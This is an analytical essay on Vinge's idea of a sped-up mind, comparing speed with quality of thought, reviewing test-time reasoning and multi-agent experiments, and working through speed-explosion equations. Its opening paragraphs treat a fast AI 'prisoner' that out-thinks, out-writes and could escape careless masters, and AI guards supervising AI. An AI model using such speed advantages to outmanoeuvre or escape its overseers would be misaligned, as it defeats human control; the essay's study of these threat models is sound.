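In Vinge's story the prisoner is never paused. The operators of a computer can halt it whenever they like, and a halted mind has no subjective time in which to plan. To get a day's thought on a question from a mind running a million times faster, they could run it for about 0.09 seconds and then halt it. The mind would have the 913 years of overnight thinking time only if they left the machine running while they slept.

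Language models already work roughly this way. A model does no computing for a user between requests, so it does not keep reasoning while the user is away. This protection comes simply from how the systems run, and an operator who sets a model to work unattended for hours gives it up.

Vinge would probably have replied that the masters will not want to pause the machine. They built a fast mind to benefit from its speed, and they lose results whenever they pause it. He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Drexler similarly wrote in *Engines of Creation* that with advanced AI or fast-replicating machines, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He thought the democracies would need a comfortable lead to proceed with caution, because they might well panic if they felt they might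 lose the race. Pausing the machine is technically easy, but masters who believed that a one-day lag could be fatal would find it hard to do.

The masters would also find it hard to keep up with the reading. If the prisoner wrote one page per hour of its own time, at a million times human speed it would produce a million pages in one clock hour. A person who read thirty pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 17 years to get through them. Wiener's worry that operators would understand the machine too late therefore also applies to a machine that gives advice. The masters could instead ask for a one-page answer and check it, which is often much quicker than finding the answer. This works well for a mathematical proof but less well for advice whose consequences take years to appear.

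Drexler had a different way of closing the gap. He thought the way institutions control other institutions suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems". A guard that thinks as fast as the prisoner could question it more often than once every 116 days. But the masters would then have to trust the guard, and they can't supervise it any better than they can the prisoner.

### The same prisoner at a hundred times human speed

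At a speed factor of 100, much of the strangeness disappears. This is also closer to the writing speeds of current language models, though those are only a rough guide to how fast the models think. The prisoner waits 17 minutes for a ten-second message, about as long as a radio signal can take to reach Mars. A novel arrives in eight minutes. Three weeks of clock time is less than six years for the prisoner, which many people could endure with that much to read, so burnout is a much smaller concern. The prisoner also learns more per subjective year, because five of those years include 18 days of the masters' messages.

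But the masters get those 18 days too. While the prisoner is still planning, they can hold meetings, sleep on a decision, notice that the advice has become odd and switch the machine off. They can also read what it writes. At a page per subjective hour, it produces 100 pages per clock hour, which four people could keep up with if each read thirty pages an hour. The masters no longer have to decide in advance how long to let it think just to have time for a considered response.

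The prisoner is still better prepared for every conversation. When a master takes an hour to think about a reply, the prisoner has four days, and overnight it has another month. That is a real advantage over people who are negotiating with it or relying on its advice, and it might be enough if they are careless. It does not justify Vinge's "little doubt", because prisoners who thought no faster than their guards have also escaped when the guards were careless.

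## Whether faster thought amounts to better thought

Vinge did not think speed was the most important way a machine could surpass people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but Vinge clearly expected that the dog would gain no human insight from them.

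Vinge used the dog example to introduce strong superhumanity, his term for a mind that thinks better than people do. He admitted that such a mind was hard to describe, but he gave some hints near the end of the essay's revised text. It could exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. It could also copy and merge pieces of itself, and its self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Higher speed alone provides none of these abilities. A person running a million times faster would still have one self of fixed size and would still receive other people's ideas a sentence at a time.

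Vinge's complaint that speculation relied on the weak model was stronger in the conference text, where he wrote "most" rather than "many". He did not argue the point at length. The weak model is convenient because a sped-up person is still a person, and anybody can guess what a person would want. He probably distrusted that convenience. Vinge thought that ordinary notions of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with slow links between them. That assumption fits a fast human but would not fit a strongly superhuman mind.

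The revision also dropped an aside in which Vinge wrote that if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". So he allowed that speed could amplify an improvement in the quality of thought, even if it could not produce one.

In 1998 he applied the same idea to sped-up uploads, which he did not expect to grow much internally. In a post preserved by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that even immortality would leave them "limited to the compass of the original blueprint". They would still look superhuman from outside, which is what matters to anyone competing with them. If an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human spent forty years on a problem, it would experience an ordinary career, but its human colleagues would get the answer in about two weeks.

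### Insects, goldfish and wristwatches

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for the 1998 debate. Thirteen did, and several of them discussed the difference between the speed of thought and its quality.

Alexander Chislenko, an artificial intelligence researcher active on the Extropians list, used a smaller animal than Vinge's as his example. He asked readers to suppose that we can already simulate the intelligence of a small insect, and that in forty years computers have a million times more memory and run a million times faster. Those gains alone would give us many very fast simulated insects. Anything better would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or some automatic process would have to evolve. Chislenko also suspected that people were excited about memory and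 speed mainly because those numbers were rising fastest at the time, as they had earlier been excited about population, energy use and space travel.

Vinge agreed about the excitement, but thought computing power was a special case because it had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. He also offered a version of Chislenko's worry himself, as a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years):

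maximum effectiveness of software = *k* × log(effectiveness of hardware)

Here *k* is a constant. Under this rule each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount, so a millionfold improvement adds only six times as much as a tenfold one. Vinge said he was not claiming the rule was true, and that he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But in a note he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware and never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind.

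He also said what evidence would change his mind. If people went on engineering software by deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If very powerful systems began to use unpredictable, biological methods, he would bet on the Singularity, and he thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Neural networks, which learn from examples and were originally inspired by the brain, began to take over the field around 2012, fourteen years after he wrote this. Engineers have since used much of their additional computing power to train larger networks. Chislenko was right that running an insect program on a faster computer doesn't make it more intelligent. But training is closer to his automatic evolution than to design by hand, and it turned out to be a good way to get better thinking from more hardware.

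Vinge had compared people trying to understand a superhuman mind with goldfish trying to understand people, but Hanson thought the comparison failed. He argued that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly about anything. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, from much more restricted ones. In Hanson's view, humans became general in this sense when they acquired language. A later mind might have far more skill and knowledge than we do, but he saw little reason to think it would have concepts nobody could explain to us. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member understands.

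Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition that had weakened over the previous five or ten years. He now found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good "intuition" because so much processing would go on beneath its awareness. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the list on 7 September, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and granted that radically different styles of thought were possible. Their positions were now fairly close. The exchange also blurred the line between speed and quality, since a flash of intuition might be a lot of fast, ordinary computation that the thinker does not notice.

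On the same day, Finney defended the intelligence of insects, arguing that an insect's crude model of a human works well enough for the insect's purposes. Butterflies avoid people, and lice and cockroaches thrive among them. He concluded that we might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds would do without coming close to understanding them, though this would not necessarily give us any influence over what they did.

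Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the list, went further than Hanson. His comment was originally a reply to Yudkowsky, who held that superhuman "Powers" would be beyond human comprehension. Sullivan compared the gap between us and them to the gap between an old PC and a new one, which differ in speed and memory but are both computers. He saw no evidence that any mind could differ from ours in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. A Power might find all of human knowledge obvious from birth and discover further truths much faster than we could, but he thought a broad-minded person with enough time and data could still learn them.

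Sullivan allowed that beings who thought a thousand times faster might "arise and swamp us all", though he considered this neither inevitable nor especially likely. If he was right that all minds can reach the same ideas, the argument from speed becomes stronger, because minds would then differ mainly in how quickly they reach those ideas and how much they can hold in memory.

Being able to follow an idea in principle also helps little once someone has fallen behind. Suppose a person can learn a discovery in a hundredth of the time it took to make. A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 would make a thousand years' worth of discoveries in one clock year, which the person would need ten years to learn. After a decade of full-time study, the person would have another ninety years of study left, because the mind would have kept making discoveries in the meantime.

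Sullivan's argument has a gap, though. He relied partly on the idea that people can act as universal Turing machines, so with enough time and paper they could carry out any computation that a computer can. But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Working through one second of an H100's arithmetic by hand, at one operation per second, would take about 32 million years, and whoever finished might have no idea what it had been about. Sullivan called his thesis "very vague" and admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

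### What the dog lacks

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind shows that speed cannot supply an ability that a mind lacks. A dog can learn, but it has no language, and most of what it learns dies with it, however fast it thinks. Speed may still add a lot to a mind that can already reason, write things down and build on them. Between the years 1000 and 2000, people went from Roman numerals to computers with much the same brains as their ancestors. That took a great many people, so it does not establish what one fast mind would achieve, but it shows that a thousand years of human life can produce major advances.

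The dog example would count against fast human minds if some important ideas were as far beyond us as algebra is beyond dogs, and there may be such ideas. Max More, who also commented in 1998, thought that a sped-up human mind would still have limited imagination and a limited ability to follow long chains of reasoning. The limit on reasoning seems less serious, because someone with plenty of time can write down a long argument and check it step by step. It is much less clear that extra time helps someone who has no good ideas.

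Chess between humans offers a rough test of whether more thinking time can make up for less skill. A grandmaster who plays twenty amateurs at once gives each of them about twenty times as long to think about a move as the grandmaster takes, and usually still wins nearly every game. But the grandmaster acquired much of that skill through perhaps ten years of serious study, and an amateur with a speed factor of 1,000 could study for ten subjective years in under four days. Not every amateur would become a grandmaster this way, but most would improve far more than they would by thinking about one position for longer.

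The value of speed depends heavily on whether the mind can use the extra time to learn. Vinge's sped-up dog mostly can't, but an upload could, at least until it reached the limits of its design.

### Chalmers and Bostrom on the two kinds of advantage

David Chalmers drew Vinge's distinction more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He separated an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they design ever faster ones. He pointed out that either could happen without the other, since machines might become enormously fast but remain at human level, or become steadily more intelligent without getting faster. He thought the two would be especially powerful in combination, as Vinge had also suggested with his example of the rewired dog.

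While Chalmers described processes, Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators in 1998, classified the minds themselves in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. His example of the first was an upload that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He illustrated the second with the difference between humans and other animals, as Vinge had. He suspected that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that a mind that was only fast could not solve in practice.

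Learning makes it harder to separate faster thought from better thought. If an upload spent a thousand subjective years studying, it might know every science better than any specialist and notice connections that no human ever had. It might still be only a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, since each step would have been humanly possible, but anyone who talked to it would probably call it smarter than a human.

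### Giving a language model more time

Language models allow a limited test of whether faster thought is better thought. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and researchers can make it write more or fewer of them without changing its parameters. A chip that ran ten times faster would let the model write ten times as much in the same time, so letting it write more is a fair substitute for running it faster.

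In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), researchers gave two models the same problems at several token budgets. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to its working to make it continue, and if it reached the budget, they cut it off and made it answer. At low budgets, each additional 500 tokens raised the accuracy of one model, R1-32B, by 3.2%. The gains then shrank, and beyond 12,000 tokens further thinking made the answers worse. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest problems kept improving up to about 8,000.

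*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that also used "Wait" to prolong the reasoning. The results of one test are below, with tokens converted into speaking time as before.

| Average thinking tokens | Time to say them aloud | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 2 minutes | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 5.5 minutes | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 80 minutes | 70.3% |

When the model's reasoning was made almost three times as long, its errors fell by more than a quarter. When the reasoning was then made another 14.5 times as long, its accuracy dropped well below the starting level. This rise and fall is common. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies that found the same pattern, but concludes that more reasoning generally helps.

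The fall is less relevant to the speed argument than the levelling-off, because the researchers were forcing models to continue after they had tried to finish. This is like an examiner telling a student to look again until the student crosses out a correct answer. A fast mind that knew when it was done could stop and keep its answer, so spare time would neither improve nor worsen the result.

Companies also sell models with several settings for how long to think, which avoids the artificial "Wait". *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, treated each setting of each model as a separate test-taker and estimated its ability on a common scale. Going from the low to the medium setting raised ability on quantitative reasoning by an average of 0.37 logits, which would raise a model's chance of answering a typical question correctly from 50% to about 59%. But for GPT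 5.4 Pro, going from the second-highest setting to the highest added only 0.012 logits, too little to distinguish from zero. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, gained only two points on the Artificial Analysis index from its top setting, which took twice as long.

Questions that depend on knowledge come closest to Vernor Vinge's example of a dog's mind, which he doubted would reach human insight by running faster. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on such questions hardly changed when it produced more than eight times as much reasoning. On one set of questions, GPT-5 gained between 3% and 5% from low to medium effort, then nothing at high effort, although it wrote more than twice as much. This is unsurprising, because thinking harder usually can't give a model a fact it never learned.

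Some reasoning problems resemble chess, where extra time helps a player in a level position but not in a hopeless one. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy stayed low at every length on the questions that models found hardest, and length made the most difference on questions that a model could solve some of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers observed the length of the attempts rather than setting it, and a model may write more because it is already struggling.

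These experiments support Vinge's view of a mind that cannot change. They tell us much less about an upload, partly because 12,000 tokens is only about an hour of speech, while Vinge was asking about a thousand years. The models' parameters also stay fixed while they think. A model can use what it has written earlier in the same attempt, but it does not gain a new skill from working on a hard problem, as a person often does.

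Faster hardware mostly lets a model of this kind reach its plateau sooner. Extra thinking stopped helping R1-32B with the hardest problems at about 8,000 tokens, which would take 80 seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second. At a thousand times that speed, the model would reach that point in 0.08 seconds and would then need more training or new information to do any better.

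## One fast mind compared with many slower ones

In his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, Max More granted that one artificial mind might think much faster than one human, but argued that a community of people could match it by dividing the work. He expected a few superfast human-level minds to change little. He thought millions of them working together would bring swift improvements, but no sharp break with the past.

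If More was right, thinking 1,000 times as fast is about as useful as having a thousand colleagues. Whether he was depends on the kind of work. Suppose a project needs 1,000 days of one person's thought. The table compares three versions of the project, ignoring time spent on coordination.

| Project | One person | 1,000 people | One mind at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent tasks of one day each | 1,000 days | 1 day | 1 day |
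| A chain of 100 one-day steps, then 900 independent tasks | 1,000 days | 101 days | 1 day |
| A chain of 1,000 one-day steps, each needing the result of the one before | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 1 day |

More's claim holds exactly for the first project and fails completely for the third. Only a tenth of the work in the second project is serial, but the thousand people still take about a hundred times as long as the fast mind.

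Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the term "serial causal depth" for the length of a chain in which each step depends on the one before. He argued that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because many discoveries were made in between, one after another. For example, somebody had to discover electricity before anybody could invent the transistor. He also pointed out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and inferred that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make. This evidence is only suggestive, because Intel was already spending about 17% of its sales on research, and Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, noted that the company might be waiting for discoveries from outside.

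Real research is rarely a pure chain, because people seldom know in advance how to take the next step. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps has a hundred possible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes a day to try. A hundred people can try them at once and finish the project in 1,000 days. One mind at *s* = 100 tries them in turn, succeeds on average about halfway through the list, and finishes in about 500 days. The group takes only about twice as long. Adding more people would not speed it up, but a mind at *s* = 10,000 would finish in about five days.

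### The cost of working together

Yudkowsky repeated a saying from the software industry, that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, made a version of it famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the people who know the project have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

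If everybody must coordinate with everybody else, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people:

pairs = *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form 499,500. If each pair talked for one hour a year, each of the thousand would spend 999 hours in conversation, about half a working year. Organisations avoid this by dividing into teams with managers, but then information passes through several people and some of it gets lost. A single fast mind doesn't have to brief anyone, but it needs good notes, since at *s* = 1,000 the work it did a calendar week ago is nearly twenty years old from its point of view.

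Even a small fixed cost of coordination limits what a team can do. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools and reacting to the results. For subtasks of equal length:

speed-up = (number of subtasks × time per subtask) ÷ (time per subtask + time to assign the work + time to combine the results)

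With a hundred one-day subtasks, half a day to assign them and half a day to combine the results, the speed-up is 50. Cutting the same work into a thousand smaller pieces raises it to 91. However finely the team divides the work, coordination still takes a day, so the speed-up can never exceed 100. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would finish the project in 2.4 hours. The example also favors large teams, because it assumes that they can assign and combine work as quickly as small ones.

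Researchers lose effort to duplication as well. Two laboratories working at the same time may make the same discovery, and the second adds little. Charles Jones allowed for this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) by raising the number of researchers, *N*, to a power λ between 0 and 1:

research output per year ∝ *N*^λ

If λ is 0.5, a hundred researchers produce ten times as much as one. A single researcher who works a hundred times faster produces a hundred times as much, provided nothing else is scarce, because that researcher does a hundred years of work each year and knows the results of their earlier work. Matching one researcher who works *s* times faster therefore takes *s*^(1/λ) ordinary researchers.

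| Speed factor of one researcher | Researchers needed if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |

The right-hand column probably stretches the formula too far, and so exaggerates the advantage of speed. The world has roughly nine million researchers. With λ at 0.5, the formula implies that they produce only 3,000 times as much as one researcher, so one ordinary scientist at *s* = 3,000 would equal all of world science, which is hard to believe. Most of those nine million work on different questions, so they duplicate each other's work much less than a hundred people in one small field do. The formula is a better guide to what happens when a field adds people than to what one person could do alone. The value of 0.5 is also only an illustration, because economists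 find it hard to separate duplication from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

### Long chains and large teams of language models

Researchers can compare serial and parallel thought directly in language models by using the same amount of computation for one long attempt or for many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a maze-like task. A model receives a jumbled list of connections between numbered points and must work out which one of two destinations is reachable from a starting point.

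In the simplest version, there are two separate paths of equal length, *L*. Mirtaheri and colleagues analysed a solver that can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. It can always find the answer with *L* − 1 lookups, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. A majority vote among such solvers doesn't help, because voting improves accuracy only when each solver is right more than half the time.

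They also proved a version of this result for language models, assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits. One sufficiently long chain of reasoning can solve any maze of this kind, and the required length grows only moderately with the size of the maze. A vote among chains of a short, fixed length does little better than chance on large mazes unless the number of chains grows extremely fast with maze size. Their experiments fitted the theory. Within a certain range of chain lengths, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model, needed many more chains to reach the same accuracy when each chain was slightly shorter.

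They chose the maze because it is hard to divide, so the result doesn't show how common such problems are. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar result on long tasks that a model carries out step by step. At each turn, the researchers compared one answer that used written reasoning with a vote among several answers that didn't, using about the same number of tokens for each. Voting helped slightly, but far less than reasoning did.

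Results on mathematics benchmarks are more mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that several open models did better when each attempt refined the previous one than when they made separate attempts and voted. *Does Thinking More always Help?* reports the opposite for smaller models. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, several separate attempts were about 22% more accurate than one chain repeatedly extended by adding "Wait", and about 47% more accurate than a single chain whose length was controlled another way. The difference may come from how the models used the later tokens. Reworking a whole solution can correct an early mistake, but a model that has already finished may have nothing useful to add. Voting also works well when a model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

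Agents that use tools are closer to More's community, because they can divide a task instead of all attempting the whole of it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They gave single agents and teams the same computing budget, so a single agent got more rounds of work instead of teammates. This is close to comparing one fast copy with several slower ones, although they measured success rather than the time taken.

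| Task | Single agent's score | Teams' scores | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | best team 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Planning how to make objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. Making an object in the video game Minecraft is usually hard to divide. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work. A better manager would have left the job to one agent, so part of the loss came from poor management. But the teams also spent a lot of effort on communication. They needed 58% to 515% more work than a single agent, depending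 on how they were organised.

Kim and colleagues found that using a team of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explained less than 40% of the variation in results. The AI models in their experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones pass the threshold on many more tasks.

### Eleven days to translate Bun

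Software provides a much larger example of divisible work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The translation took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good, but he also published an hourly record of the changes.

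Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over those 11 days, at most four at a time, each with 16 copies of Claude. The code was in 1,448 files, and a copy could translate one file without waiting for the others. It helped that he had first spent three hours working out common rules with Claude and tried them on three files. The copies still ran into the kind of coordination problem Brooks described. About two minutes into the full run, they began overwriting each other's work because they shared a folder and were using commands that affected all of it. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies among four separate folders.

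On 4 May the copies added about 796,000 lines of translated code, most of them within nine hours. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," Sumner writes. Most of the remaining ten days went on making the parts work together. The hardest errors came from circular dependencies, where two parts of the program each need the other. Fixing these exposed about 16,000 more errors, which 64 copies could again divide among themselves. When the full test suite first ran, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, but fixing those took another day and a half on Linux alone.

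One fast copy could also have done the job. The whole project produced 690 million tokens, or about 730 per second over the 11 days. At 71 tokens per second, the best measured speed for GPT-6 Astra, one copy would have needed 112 days to write them. A copy about ten times faster would have matched the combined output of all 64, without the risk of overwriting another copy's work. Its speed would not have shortened the time it spent waiting for tests to run.

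Translation suits a team unusually well. Every file had an original to work from, and more than a million automatic checks could show whether the result worked. In another project, described by Anthropic, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

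The solution was to let an established compiler handle most of the kernel, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. This supports More, since a job that seemed indivisible could be divided once somebody found the right way to split it. But the method worked only because a finished compiler already existed. Some bugs also appear only when two files interact, and those are harder to divide among agents.

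### Blind spots

A single mind, however fast, can keep missing the same thing. Suppose a problem needs an unusual idea that 1% of researchers would think of. Among 300 researchers with different backgrounds, the chance that at least one has the idea is about 95%. One researcher working 300 times faster may still have a chance close to 1%, if the problem requires a different way of looking at it rather than more time.

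Albert Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one that worked. Meanwhile other physicists developed nuclear physics and quantum field theory. At a thousand times human speed, he could have done the same thirty years of work in 11 days. He might have given up sooner, or used the following week to learn the newer physics, but speed alone would not have made him do either.

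This is the strongest point in favour of a community, but it applies to a community of different people. Copies of one machine share whatever blind spots it started with. Sumner reduced the problem by having at least two other copies of Claude review each change. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught serious errors, including one that would have freed the same memory twice, but 19 known faults got through. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, a kind of mistake that the author and the reviewers would all be likely to miss.

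A fast mind can vary its thinking by studying another field or returning to a problem after years away. But one person with one temperament would still be choosing what to study next.

### What an owner would run

The owner of a human-equivalent machine would have to choose between running a few copies fast and many copies slowly. If computing power converted freely into either speed or copies, the Jones formula would favour a single copy at the highest possible speed, because output is proportional to speed but only to the number of copies raised to the power λ. In practice, computing power does not convert freely into extra speed.

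Language-model services already face this choice. In the time an H100 takes to read Llama 3 70B's parameters once, it could do the arithmetic for roughly 150 tokens. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user in the group. The chip must also read the text of each conversation, so a larger group produces more tokens in total but each user waits a little longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price to customers who can wait up to a day for their results, which lets the companies do that work when their chips would otherwise be less busy.

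Spreading the model over more chips makes it faster but greatly reduces total output. Erdil's fastest arrangement uses 24 H100s to generate a single stream of 152 tokens per second. Run separately, each chip would generate about 47, for a total of more than 1,100. The owner can have one copy that is 3.2 times faster or 24 slower ones. If λ is 0.5, the 24 copies do 4.9 times as much research as one slow copy, which is more than the fast copy does. But when each step depends on the one before, the fast copy finishes in less than a third of the time.

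The owner can also switch between the two, running 24 copies on the chips while there are many approaches to try, then one fast copy when everything depends on the next step. A human community can divide its work similarly, but it cannot turn 24 people into one person who thinks three times faster.

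## Computers that speed up their own improvement

An owner with a fixed set of chips can run minds faster only by running fewer copies. If those minds design better chips, the owner can have both more speed and more copies. In *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky used this possibility to argue for what Chalmers later called a speed explosion. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years, and Yudkowsky credited this pace to "constant, unenhanced minds", meaning human brains that did not get faster themselves. He then supposed that the engineers were human-equivalent minds running on the computers they designed.

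Their first doubling takes two years, as it would for people. They then move to the new machines and think twice as fast, so the next two years' work takes one year on the clock. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so by this reasoning computing speed becomes infinite four years after computers match people. Most of the growth comes at the end. After ten doublings, when the designers think about 1,000 times faster than a person, 34 hours remain. After twenty, at about a million times human speed, two minutes remain. The designers would not notice the acceleration, because each doubling would still take them two subjective years. Getting from human speed to a million times human speed would take them 40 subjective years.

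The four-year figure assumes that the designers wait for a full doubling before they move to faster machines. If they benefit from each small improvement immediately, the speed factor grows according to

d*s*/d*t* = *k* × *s*², where *k* = ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per year

One factor of *s* appears because each improvement multiplies the existing speed, as in ordinary compound growth, and the other because the designers do *s* years of work in every clock year. Starting from *s* = 1, the solution is *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *kt*), which becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic. Exponential growth has only one factor of *s* and never becomes infinite, however high the rate.

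### Solomonoff's budget and Moravec's equations

Solomonoff had derived a result of this kind eleven years earlier, using the number of machines instead of their speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years while humans worked on it alone, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, with machines counted as members. Once the machines matched the humans in number, costs would halve every two years. He wrote *c* for the size of the community, *x* for the computing power a dollar buys and *R* for the rate of spending on machines:

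d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The constant *A* is ln 2 ÷ 4, which gives the four-year halving when *c* is 1. The feedback arises because more machine scientists make computing cheaper, so the same budget buys even more of them. *R* is 1 when each year's spending is enough, at the starting price, to buy machines equal to the whole human community.

| Spending (*R*) | Years until *c* becomes infinite, according to Solomonoff |
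|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 |

An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait for the infinity less than five times as long, because much of the progress comes from falling prices.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring the total down to $100 million. If somebody then spent $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would be about 11 years away, around 2036.

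He did not expect a literal infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he called the continued exponential fall in cost the critical assumption. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but he wrote that beyond those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely.

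Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from the world's stock of knowledge, *W*. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed, *V*, so that *V* = e^*W*. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, *V* follows Yudkowsky's equation, apart from the units. Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture, in which people keep working steadily while machines gradually overtake them:

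d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*

If people working alone would double computing speed every two years, then in Moravec's mixed case speed becomes infinite exactly two years after the machines' contribution equals the people's. When the machines contribute a thousandth as much as the people, that point is still 20 years away. Progress is then only 0.1% faster than it would be without the machines, so anyone looking for the feedback in the historical record would probably miss it.

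Moravec called the assumption that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge (*V* = e^*W*) "surely too optimistic". It holds if each discovery multiplies the effect of all the others, as better sorting methods, processor designs and types of circuit can. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He therefore tried weaker assumptions, and was surprised by how far he could go before the infinity disappeared. It remained when computing power grew as the square of knowledge, but disappeared when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge.

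Four years later, Moravec (2003) replaced these equations with a single rule, d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He found that *x* reaches infinity in a finite time for any value of *p* above 1. He gave no units, so the table below converts his result to years by assuming that the first doubling would take two years at the initial growth rate.

| Exponent (*p*) | Years to infinity |
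|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 |
| 1.1 | 29 |
| 1.01 | 289 |
| 1 | never |

Whether the equation contains an infinity is therefore a poor guide to what people living through the growth would experience. With *p* at 1.01, the equation does contain one, but the growth would look much like an ordinary Moore's law for a lifetime. Speed that doubles every three months never becomes infinite, yet it grows by a factor of about 1,000 in two and a half years.

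### When each doubling is harder than the last

Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling takes two years of thought. Engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, so later doublings may take more. Suppose each doubling needs *r* times as much work as the one before. The designers also think twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *r*/2 times as long as the last. For *r* below 2, the total is

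2 ÷ (1 − *r*/2) years

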